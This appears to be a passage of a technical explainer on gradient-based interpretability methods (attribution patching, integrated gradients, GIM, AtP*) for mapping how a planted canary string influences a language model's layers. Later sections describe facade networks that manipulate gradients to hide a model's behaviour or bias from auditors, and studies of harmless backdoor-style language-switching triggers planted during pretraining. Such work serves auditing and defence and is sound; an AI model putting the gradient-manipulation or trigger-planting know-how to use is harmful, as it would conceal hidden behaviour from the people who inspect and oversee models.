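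Experimenters usually average the results over many canary–control pairs, since any one pair may be atypical. If a head raises $M$ for some pairs and lowers it for others, the signed average can be near zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore average absolute values. This discards the sign, and noise no longer cancels out, so experimenters need to average the results for control canaries the same way before comparing them with planted ones.

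Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the prompt about John and Mary in GPT-2 Small. The estimate worked well for the outputs of individual attention heads and for most whole attention and MLP layers, but badly for the first MLP and for complete residual vectors. Nanda attributes some of the trouble to layer normalisation, which is sensitive to the size of a patch relative to the rest of the stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work without layer normalisation in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, but attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, so other nonlinear steps probably matter more.

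Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, on the five most influential components in fourteen combinations of model and task. It was 15% to 22% when the model had to pick a name out of the prompt, and 42% to 69% when it had to complete a fact. Copying a locker code resembles the first task, which is encouraging. But Zhang and Wang also changed the prompts differently, swapping one name for another in the name task and putting in a random token in the fact task. The closer match between the original and changed prompts may explain the smaller error, which would be another reason to choose control canaries carefully.

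Errors can also vary with depth. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. For most of the changes tested, attribution patching tracked activation patching reasonably well in early layers but increasingly underestimated the effects in later ones. A layer profile with this error would overstate the importance of early layers relative to later ones.

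### Why every layer has the same total

To first order, the total attribution across all positions is the same after every layer, so plotting the totals does not show at which layer the canary matters most.

To see why, join the residual vectors of all positions after layer $\ell$ into one long vector $H_\ell$, with gradient $G_\ell$. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the output of the next layer, $H_{\ell+1}$, changes with $H_\ell$. The chain rule uses $J$ to carry the gradient down a layer, and the same matrix carries a small difference between the runs up a layer:

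$$G_\ell = J^\top G_{\ell+1} \qquad\qquad \Delta H_{\ell+1} \approx J\,\Delta H_\ell$$

Putting these together gives

$$G_\ell \cdot \Delta H_\ell = G_{\ell+1}^\top J\,\Delta H_\ell \approx G_{\ell+1} \cdot \Delta H_{\ell+1}$$

The total is about the same after every layer, and about equal to the difference in $M$ between the two runs, because the later layers of an ordinary transformer receive only the residual stream. Replacing the control run's stream at every position with its values from the canary run, after any layer, would make the rest of the run identical to the canary run.

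In a real model the totals won't be exactly equal, because the layers are not linear. The differences let us check the method without extra computation. If $M$ is 5 in one run and −5 in the other, every layer should total 10. A total of 4 means that the gradient at that layer poorly approximates the change between the runs, not that the layer has lost most of the canary's influence.

*DeltaTrace* (2026) makes the equality exact by replacing derivatives with slopes measured between the two runs. For a nonlinear function $f$ whose input is $u_0$ in one run and $u_1$ in the other, it uses

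$$\frac{f(u_1) - f(u_0)}{u_1 - u_0}$$

and proves that the contributions of the inputs then add up exactly to the change in the output. An older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes equal totals as one of its rules. In that method, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, the scores at each layer must add up to the model's output. A flat profile there is a matter of definition and contains no information about the model.

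A layer profile becomes informative only when the experimenter splits each total, either by position or by component.

### A two-layer example

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what the split adds. Suppose it has two positions, each holding a single number instead of a vector. The canary position holds 1 in the canary run and 0 in the control run. The last position starts at 0 in both runs. Layer 1 adds 0.5 times the canary position's value to the last position. Layer 2 adds 0.5 times the canary position's value plus 1 times the value already at the last position. The metric $M$ is twice the final value of the last position.

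In the canary run, the last position goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, so $M$ is 3. In the control run everything stays at 0, so the values below are also the differences between the runs.

| | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary position: value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canary position: gradient | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Canary position: attribution | 3 | 1 | 0 |
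| Last position: value | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Last position: gradient | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Last position: attribution | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total attribution | 3 | 3 | 3 |

We compute the gradients by working backward. After layer 2, one extra unit at the last position adds 2 to $M$, and a unit at the canary position adds nothing because no later layer can copy it to the last position. After layer 1, a unit at the last position adds 4 because layer 2 doubles it, and a unit at the canary position adds 1 because layer 2 copies half of it to the last position. Before layer 1, a unit at the canary position adds 3. It adds 1 through layer 2, as before, and 2 more because layer 1 copies half of it to the last position, where each unit adds 4.

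The total attribution is 3 at every layer, but its split across positions follows the canary's influence. All the attribution starts at the canary position, two thirds has reached the last position after layer 1, and the rest arrives in layer 2. Since this model is linear, activation patching gives the same numbers. For example, putting the canary run's value of 0.5 into the last position of the control run after layer 1 raises $M$ from 0 to 2.

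Before layer 1, the gradient at the last position is 4, the largest in the table, but the attribution is zero. Any change at that position would have a large effect on $M$, but the canary's signal has not yet reached it. Similarly, the embedding of the final "is" in the locker prompt is identical in both runs, so its attribution is exactly zero, though its gradient may well be large.

A layer profile based on gradient norms would not show this distinction. If we combine the gradients at the two positions into one vector, its length is 5 before layer 1, about 4.1 after it, and 2 after layer 2. This decline would occur even without a canary in the prompt, because this model's gradients are the same for every input. The peak at the start is therefore not evidence that the canary acts mainly there.

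### Splitting a layer by component

The alternative is to score what each layer adds to the stream rather than everything in it. A component's attribution is the difference in its output between the two runs, multiplied by the gradient at the point where that output is added. In the toy model, layer 1 adds 0.5 at the last position and the gradient at that point is 4, so its attribution is 2. Layer 2 adds 1 where the gradient is 2, so its attribution is also 2.

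The two scores add up to 4, although $M$ is only 3. Layer 2 doubles what layer 1 wrote, and both scores include the resulting unit of $M$. Nanda notes that attributions add up within a layer (the scores of all the heads in layer 7 sum to the score of that attention layer) but not across layers. It would therefore be a mistake to divide each layer's score by the sum and report that "layer 12 accounts for 30% of the effect".

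We can avoid the double counting by crediting each component only for its direct effect, which reaches the output without passing through any other component. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does something similar for the small parts it divides a model's weights into. It blocks the gradient from flowing through every part except the source, then multiplies the remaining gradient by the source's activation strength. In the toy model, the 0.5 that layer 1 wrote has a direct effect of 1 and layer 2 has a direct effect of 2, so the sum is 3 again.

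We now have three reasonable ways to compare the layers, and they give three different answers.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution that moves from the canary position to the last position | 2 | 1 |
| Total effect of what the layer writes | 2 | 2 |
| Direct effect of what the layer writes | 1 | 2 |

In the same network, layer 1 does most of the fetching, layer 2 makes the larger direct contribution to the output, and removing either layer has an equally large effect. Anyone claiming that a particular layer is responsible for a canary's effect needs to specify which of these three senses they mean.

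Researchers often plot the combined scores of each layer's attention heads. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* did this for features that represent spatial relations in vision-language models, and the curves typically peaked in the middle layers. Such peaks are consistent with the equal-total result because the heads write only part of what is in the stream.

A single head can act in two ways, by changing which positions it attends to or by carrying different information from the same positions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that 90% of the effect of replacing a whole internal state remained when the attention weights were frozen. The same may hold for the locker prompt, since the code changes but its position does not. An experimenter could check this by repeating the patches with the attention weights frozen at their control values.

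For a finer map, gradients can also be used to score the connections between components, such as the one from a head in layer 5 to an MLP in layer 8. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates for connections matched the measured effects only loosely, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, and were about twice as large on average. The estimates were still useful for finding important connections, but their sizes need checking before anyone relies on them.

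### What a map costs

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests, while attribution patching covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda counts a backward pass as roughly two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes in total.

For the locker prompt in GPT-2 Small, patching the residual stream directly takes only 80 runs, one for each cell that can matter. Attribution patching is also least accurate for complete residual vectors, so there is little reason to use gradients for this map. There is more reason to use them for finer maps, which require many more runs. Testing each of the model's 144 attention heads at the seven positions from the canary onward takes about 1,000 runs, and testing each of its 36,864 MLP neurons at those positions would take about 258,000.

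The gap grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes 30,000 times less compute than activation patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt. The backward pass can be faster than Nanda's rule implies with weight gradients turned off. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069.

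The usual compromise is to estimate every component's effect with gradients, then test the highest-scoring components by activation patching. This corrects overestimates, but a component whose score is too low is never tested. Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2, a head in layer 4 that helps the model detect repeated names. It had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so testing only the top 20 would have missed it. One known cause of such underestimates is saturation, where a small change has almost no effect although a large one would.

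Testing some of the low-scoring components helps too. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They therefore patched a representative sample of neurons, took the median error and used it to correct the estimates for the rest. In Gemma-2-9B, with 256 patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time on only the highest-scoring neurons.

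Kramár and colleagues instead use random samples to check for missed effects. After removing the components already known to matter, they patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate how large an effect could still be hidden among them. In a canary experiment, this gives an upper limit on how much of the canary's route could be missing from the map.

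## When gradients misstate a layer's influence

Attribution patching multiplies a slope by a distance, so it fails when the slope changes along the way. Suppose the output metric depends on some number inside the model through the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If the number is −6 in the control run and 6 in the canary run, the output rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a change of about 0.995. But the slope of the curve at 6 is only about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the distance of 12 gives an estimate of 0.03. The slope is the same at −6, so a gradient from the control run gives the same wrong estimate.

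### Saturation and integrated gradients

This failure, called saturation, can occur in any attention head. A head computes attention scores by multiplying the current position's query vector by the key vector from each available position, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid of that key's score. A head that gives "qiv" 0.25% of its attention in one run and 99.75% in the other would produce the numbers above.

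Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replace the slope at one end with the average slope along the whole path. In their method, integrated gradients, the attribution to entry $i$ of an input $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$, is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the sigmoid, integrating the slope from −6 to 6 gives the full rise of 0.995. A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Four gradients, taken at the midpoints of four equal segments, give 0.96, and twelve give 0.995. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually came within 5% of the right total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

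The attributions to all the entries add up to $M(x) - M(x')$. This property, called completeness, lets the experimenter check whether the sum has enough steps. In the locker example, integrating over the whole residual stream makes the total exactly 10 after every layer and improves the individual scores.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the sigmoid's baseline were 0 instead of −6, the attribution would be about 0.5. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding baseline. With it, the locker prompt's attributions would account for the difference from a blank input, and words such as "code" would receive some of the attribution. With the "bexlo" prompt as the baseline, the nine tokens that the prompts share get exactly zero attribution at the embeddings, and "qiv" and "rat" together account for the whole difference. A canary experiment usually needs this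 second comparison.

Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of a straight path. Suppose $M$ is the smaller of two numbers that both start at 0, and the first rises to 1 while the second rises to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one throughout the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes one number at a time and averages over both orders, gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that each set fixes the kind of path in advance.

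Kramár and colleagues correct the gradient's errors in attention with less compute. They recompute the softmax exactly with the patched key or query and use the gradient only for the steps after it. Correcting every key and query this way takes less compute than two forward passes. They tested Pythia-12B on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country. Many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were keys and queries whose patches substantially changed the attention weights, and the correction recovered many of them.

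### Self-repair

A component can also look unimportant because the rest of the network compensates when it changes. Suppose the locker prompt mentions "qivrat" twice, and a head at the final position gives 49% of its attention to each mention and 2% to an unrelated token. If the first mention's score falls, the softmax moves most of the lost weight to the second mention, which carries the same information, so the output barely changes.

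Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive what this does to the gradient. If $a_j$ is the attention score for position $j$, $s_j$ is its weight after the softmax and $g_j$ is the rate at which the output changes with that weight, then

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

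In the example, let $g$ be 10 for both mentions and 0 for the unrelated token. The two mentions cancel in the sum, so the gradient for the first mention's score is 0.49 × 0.02 × 10, or about 0.1. If the second mention were an unrelated word with the same attention weight, the gradient would be about 2.5. The formula also covers saturation, because when $s_j$ is close to 1, every other weight is close to 0 and the gradient is small.

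Activation patching has the same problem here. If the experimenter patches only one of the scores, the softmax compensates in the real run too, so estimating the effect of a single patch more accurately would not help. Edin and colleagues found cases of this kind in every input they examined. The average number per input ranged from 65 to 1,200, depending on the model and dataset.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), estimates what would happen if several interacting parts changed together. It leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

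- **Softmax temperature.** GIM computes the softmax gradient from flatter attention weights. At the temperature of 2 that the paper uses, the unrelated token's weight rises from 2% to about 9%, so the two mentions no longer cancel almost everything.
- **Layer normalisation.** Removing one component's output can shorten the residual vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains. GIM treats the scaling factor as a constant, which leaves this compensation out of the gradient.
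- **Products.** When two factors depend on the same input, the gradient counts the input's effect once through each. GIM divides by two.

The paper illustrates the third change with an input of 3 that is multiplied by weights of 4 and 5, after which the two results are multiplied together to give 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the gradient estimate is 360, so halving it gives the correct answer. Halving would be wrong for a small change. Moving the input from 3 to 2.9 lowers the product by 11.8, which the ordinary gradient estimates as 12 and the halved one as 6. Canary and control runs often differ only slightly in later parts of the network, so this correction could make their scores worse.

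Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark that keeps a model's highest-scoring connections, replaces the rest with values from another prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. GIM's average score was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for a version of integrated gradients, 0.93 for attribution patching and 0.27 for random scores. On a second measure, which ignores whether a connection helps or hurts, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. Of GIM's changes, the softmax correction usually contributed least. In a related test, which removes the top-scoring tokens from yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.2 1B scored 0.69 with full GIM, 0.68 without the softmax correction and 0.36 without the normalisation change.

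Zhang and Wang found the opposite when they compared GIM with activation patching, one head at a time. GIM was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. When GPT-2 had to pick a name out of a prompt, the error was 55% with GIM and 18% without it.

The results are compatible because the benchmark removes many connections at once, while Zhang and Wang patched heads separately. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the name task, GIM scored higher on the benchmark (2.02) than real patches of single connections (1.21). Ordinary attribution patching, checked with real patches, is therefore the better choice for finding out what happens when one head loses the canary's signal. GIM is more suitable for finding a group of components that carry the signal together, especially if the canary appears more than once.

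### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose a head adds 10 to $M$ directly but causes a later layer to subtract 9, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the later layer's response by 10%, the estimated effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues deal with this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by one less than the number of layers, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that subtracts 9 gives an estimate of 10, blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The adjusted average is (10 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1.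 It matches the true effect only by luck, but an estimate of this size would be enough to select the head for real patching.

This technique is called GradDrop, and together with the recomputed softmax it makes up the method AtP\*. In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. Two of these neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, the pattern that cancellation would produce.

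However, GradDrop adds a backward pass for every layer and discards the sign of the effect. It also helps less when the experimenter averages over many prompts, because the paths rarely cancel in the same way on every prompt. For attention components, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts and only the softmax correction for a larger set. A canary experiment with many canary–control pairs would usually call for only the softmax correction.

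### Measuring the curvature

These corrections target particular steps in the network. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation, then

$$\text{true effect} = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. The second uses $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, to account for how the slope changes in the direction of the patch. A second backward pass computes $H\delta$ without building $H$. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

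For the sigmoid, adding the second term raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.21, still far from 0.995. Dividing the distance into five equal steps and applying the correction at each gives 0.99. Zhang and Wang tested both versions against activation patching. The table shows the error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
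|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The one-step correction increased Pythia's error because the patches were so large that the correction overshot. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama, since this version needs separate runs for every head. Neither method helped much on the factual task. Integrating along a patch should give its exact effect if the steps are small enough, so either ten steps were too few or the error has another source. A canary that the model recalls from training may well behave more like a fact than like a name in the prompt, in which case its map would need more real patches.

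The second term can also help detect errors. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate, and a ratio near 1 means that the curvature could change the estimate's magnitude or even its sign. In one test on Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. On the name task, high ratios were concentrated in layers 11 to 15, which contain the heads that perform the task, so a layer map may be least accurate around its peak.

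Averaging over more canaries does not necessarily remove these errors. Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching tends to misjudge the same component in the same direction across prompts of one task. They measured the errors on some prompts by real patching, then used them to correct the average effects on others, which reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion. Using the same measurements directly as estimates of the average effects was 6 to 15 times worse, apparently because a component's error varies less between prompts than its effect does. The correction saves computation only in studies of up to a few thousand prompts.

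### Comparing layers of different scale

Even exact gradients can give a misleading layer profile because, in many transformers, the residual vector grows longer as each layer adds to it. Suppose its length is 50 after layer 2 and 500 after layer 11. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 would turn it by about 6 degrees after layer 2 and about half a degree after layer 11. Later layers receive the vector through layer normalisation, which keeps its direction but not its length, so the same change has roughly a tenth of the effect at layer 11. The gradient norm would therefore fall about tenfold between the two layers even if both were equally important.

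Multiplying the gradient norm by the length of the residual vector removes much of this bias. The product measures sensitivity to a proportional change, such as 1% of the vector's length, instead of a fixed one. It doesn't show whether the canary causes such a change, but attribution patching does. Attribution patching also needs no further scaling, because doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them would halve the gradient and double the difference in activations between the runs, leaving their product unchanged.

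We can write the attribution in one cell of the map as

$$A_{\ell,t} = \|g_{\ell,t}\|\;\|\Delta h_{\ell,t}\|\,\cos\theta_{\ell,t}$$

where $\Delta h_{\ell,t}$ is the difference between the runs and $\theta_{\ell,t}$ is the angle between it and the gradient. Plotting the three factors separately would show whether a peak comes from a sensitive layer, a large difference between the runs, or a difference that points in the direction the output depends on.

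If we normalise each layer's scores by dividing them by their maximum, every layer peaks at 1, so we can compare positions within a layer but not one layer with another. Dividing by the typical score of control canaries at the same layer is safer, because it removes the scale that all the strings share and keeps what is specific to the planted string.

Layer normalisation complicates attribution patching too. For patches of the whole residual stream, Nanda suggested freezing the scaling factor (treating it as a constant), as GIM later did. Kramár and colleagues worked out the effect in a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. If the two runs' vectors have the same length but point in different directions, freezing the factor gives the exact answer. If they point in the same direction and one is 10% longer, the ordinary gradient is exact and freezing is off by 10%. Freezing almost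 always helps when the angle between the vectors is more than 60 degrees, and it often hurts when the angle is smaller.

In the locker prompt, the vectors for "qiv" and "bex" may be far apart at the embeddings, while those at position 11 probably stay close for many layers. Neither version would then be best for the whole map, and switching between them partway up could create a step in the profile unrelated to the canary. Patching the residual stream directly avoids this problem and takes little compute for a prompt this short.

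### Manipulated gradients

A developer can also make a model's gradients misleading on purpose. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small "facade" network to give nearly uniform predictions while having large gradients at a chosen place, such as the first word of the input. They then merged it layer by layer with a BERT classifier, so that the two networks ran side by side and their outputs were added together. Because the facade's predictions were nearly uniform, BERT still determined the merged model's predictions, even though the facade dominated its gradients.

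The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of film-review sentences. Yet gradient times embedding gave the first word the highest attribution in 99.5% of them, up from 8.3%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the predictions matched 98% of the time, and the first word's share rose from 0.6% to 98.3%. The manipulation was weaker on question answering, where that share reached 49%. In another experiment, the team hid the gender bias of a model that classified biographies as those of surgeons or physicians.

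A function that oscillates quickly can have steep slopes but almost no effect. For example, 0.001 sin(10,000x) never moves more than 0.001 from zero, but its slope reaches 10. Averaging along a path cancels most of these slopes, which may explain why integrated gradients were less affected. With this method, the first word ranked highest in only 2.8% of the film reviews, compared with 2.2% before the merger. Wang and colleagues instead credit the fact that integrated gradients are the same for any two models that compute the same function. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that ordinary gradients have this property too, so it can't be the whole explanation. The protection was also incomplete, since the figure for integrated gradients rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues first trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

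A facade aimed at the first word would not distort attribution patching on the locker prompt, because the vectors at that position are the same in both runs. A facade aimed at the position of the code could still distort the results. The layer totals might then depart from the true difference of 10, but real patches would be a stronger check, since the facade's components hardly change the output.

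Experimenters who train their own model have little reason to expect that anyone has deliberately manipulated its gradients. The risk is greater for an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide, because two models can make the same predictions and still have different gradients.

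## A planted trigger traced through a language model

An auditor who suspects that a model has hidden behaviour may look for a planted trigger, a string that sets the behaviour off. The trigger is a training canary when the developer plants it and an input canary when a user later puts it in a prompt. Researchers at Inria, a French computer science institute, planted two harmless triggers in a family of language models and in 2026 published three studies of what happens inside the models when a trigger appears.

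### A Latin phrase that switches the language

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes three English–French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, the team mixed in English texts that switch to French right after the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". One sample, reprinted in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), lists the kinds of organisation that a meeting on broadband is meant for. The trigger phrase appears halfway through the list, which then continues in French with "écoles, centres technologiques communautaires". Other texts switch to German after a second Latin phrase.

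Each trigger had 25,600 such texts, and the models trained on each text once. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the French trigger appeared about once every 160 million tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an English prompt ends with the trigger, the model continues in French 98.9% of the time. Far fewer texts would probably not be enough. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) mentions early tests on another model family, Apertus, which did not switch reliably after its developers planted only 50 triggered conversations and repeated them twice.

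A change of language is convenient to study because it is harmless and an experimenter can measure it by comparing the logits of French and English tokens.

### Real and fake triggers

For each real trigger, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake ones as control canaries, also in Latin and with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They took 1,000 English passages from after the models' training cutoff, cut each one at a random point between 20 and 100 words, and added either the real trigger or a fake one. As the output metric, they used the log probability of the first token of the French or German translation of the passage's continuation. They then patched activations from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs.

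Patching the residual stream showed that the information distinguishing the real trigger from a fake one collects early at the trigger's last token. This took the first two to four of 32 layers in the 8B model and the first four to seven of 40 in the 24B model. With German, the information in the smallest model first appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one only around layer 12.

Patching single attention heads in the 8B model had the largest effects mostly in the upper third of the network. This is consistent with the early result from the residual stream, which measures by which layer the information has reached the last token. Patching heads tests which heads help turn that information into French or German words.

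To test whether these late heads exist only for the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues ran a second comparison without any trigger, between an English passage and its French translation, each followed by French text. In the 8B model, five of the ten most influential heads for the French trigger were also among the top ten for ordinary French. The overlap for German was six heads, and across all three model sizes the overlap ranged from three to six. Two random sets of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also ranked high for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so they seem to be part of how the models ordinarily process language.

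A random set is a lenient comparison, though, because heads near the output may rank high for many behaviours. Ten heads from an unrelated task would make a fairer baseline. The outputs of the shared heads are better evidence. In the 8B model, the average output of one head in layer 27 under the French trigger resembled its output after ordinary French text (a cosine similarity of 0.37), while similarities between its French and German outputs were closer to zero.

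Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict than removing random heads did, both with and without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is almost a default for these models, since a quarter to two fifths of their training tokens were French, and that other heads can take over. If so, the output of the shared heads can push the model towards French, but the model can write French without them.

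### How nine tokens reach one position

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail, usually with 100 prompts. The trigger is nine tokens long and comes at the end of the prompt, so the model predicts the next word from the trigger's last token. For the comparison run, they replaced the embeddings of the nine tokens with random noise and averaged over five noise draws per prompt.

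Their output metric, $D$, is the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. They report each patch as a percentage of the gap between the two runs:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noise}}}{D_{\text{trigger}} - D_{\text{noise}}}$$

The median of $D$ was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. At those values, a patch that raised $D$ from −0.9 to 3.1 would recover about 62% of the difference.

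Kulumba and colleagues first restored the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. They number the layers from 0, so the last is layer 31. Recovery was close to zero in the earliest layers and rose through layers 3 to 7, reaching about the halfway point at layers 4 and 5. As a control, they restored all nine trigger positions together, and recovery was about 100% from layer 0 onward.

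The control had to come out this way because the two prompts differ only at those nine positions. It still checks the procedure, and it rules out the possibility that the early values were low because the model lacked the information. The information was in the model from the start, but at other positions.

Only attention can move information between token positions, so Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 to find the ones responsible. No head recovered more than about 3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. They conclude that the transfer is spread across many heads.

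That is probably right, but the 3% is weak evidence of how much the model depends on any one head. Each patch puts one head's output into a run where the other heads still read noise. If later layers respond only to evidence of all three Latin words together, patching a head that supplies one word will recover very little, even if the trigger would fail without that head. Removing each early head from a triggered run would help distinguish minor heads from essential ones.

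A second control used the same nine tokens in random order to test whether they favour French simply because they look Latin. That explains little of the effect, since the model preferred French on 98% of triggered prompts but only 12% of scrambled ones. Scrambling also reduced the effects of all 128 heads to almost nothing.

The order of the words matters far less than the order of the tokens within each word. The trigger still worked at least 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time when the words were fully reversed. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads assemble tokens into words and then add the words together at the last position. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, most rearrangements would leave the signal intact.

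The choice of noise affected the apparent location of the trigger's influence. In 6 of 10 test cases, the noise made the model produce repeated characters, fragments of code or similar output instead of English. The team therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". Recovery stayed within about 3 percentage points of the earlier figures at layers 7, 15 and 31, but rose from 1% to 47% at layer 3.

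Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise leaves the later heads nothing usable to read at the other trigger positions, so a signal restored at layer 3 cannot develop further. A recovery of 47% at layer 3 puts the halfway point at about that layer, although they treat the location as unchanged. This is a layer or two earlier than with noise, and closer to Lasnier and colleagues' estimate from fake triggers. Matched control strings therefore seem the better way to locate where a trigger takes effect.

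### A signal that language probes miss

The trigger's signal stays at the last position between the early layers and the final layer. Kulumba and colleagues tried to follow it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They trained one probe per layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 sentence pairs.

The probes identified ordinary French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, though, the probability they gave for French was near zero through most of the middle and later layers, and they clearly missed the signal from layer 17 to layer 26. The probability rose to about 1 at the last layer. The signal was present throughout, because corrupting the last position at any single layer of a triggered run stopped the switch to French. Using English words for the corruption removed around 95% of the trigger's effect.

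Kulumba and colleagues interpret the signal as travelling in directions orthogonal to the one that normally separates French from English, but their own check weakens this interpretation. When they measured the French–English direction separately for each sentence pair, the pairs agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. Most of the blind stretch therefore had no stable French–English direction to which the signal could be orthogonal.

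The probes' training set also had only 60 sentences. Each residual vector has 4,096 numbers, so many different probes could separate those sentences perfectly, and some of those probes might have detected the trigger. The safer conclusion is that a probe for a behaviour can miss a signal that later causes that behaviour.

Attribution patching should be less vulnerable to this problem because it starts from the actual difference between two runs, whereas a probe relies on the form that French usually takes at a given layer. Kulumba and colleagues did not try attribution patching here, so this is a prediction.

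They also patched the output of each MLP at the last position. From layer 5 to layer 30, the recoveries were negative, between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues regard these values as an artefact of the patching, not as evidence that the middle MLPs push the model away from French. An MLP's output in the triggered run is suited to a residual stream that contains the trigger's signal, but the patch adds it to a stream that contains the effects of noise. Later layers then receive a combination that would not normally occur.

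This is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out that the MLPs really do suppress French. Removing each MLP's contribution from a triggered run would test this, since the surrounding activations would be intact. If $D$ rose, that MLP had been suppressing the switch.

### The last layer's share

The MLP in layer 31 had by far the largest effect of any component, with a recovery of about 62%. Context mismatch is less of a concern here because no later layer has to process the patched result. Attention in layer 17 had the second-largest effect, at 22%, but this varied widely between prompts. Switching off that layer's attention also did little to suppress the trigger. Lasnier and colleagues had also found a head in layer 17 that responded to both the French and the German trigger.

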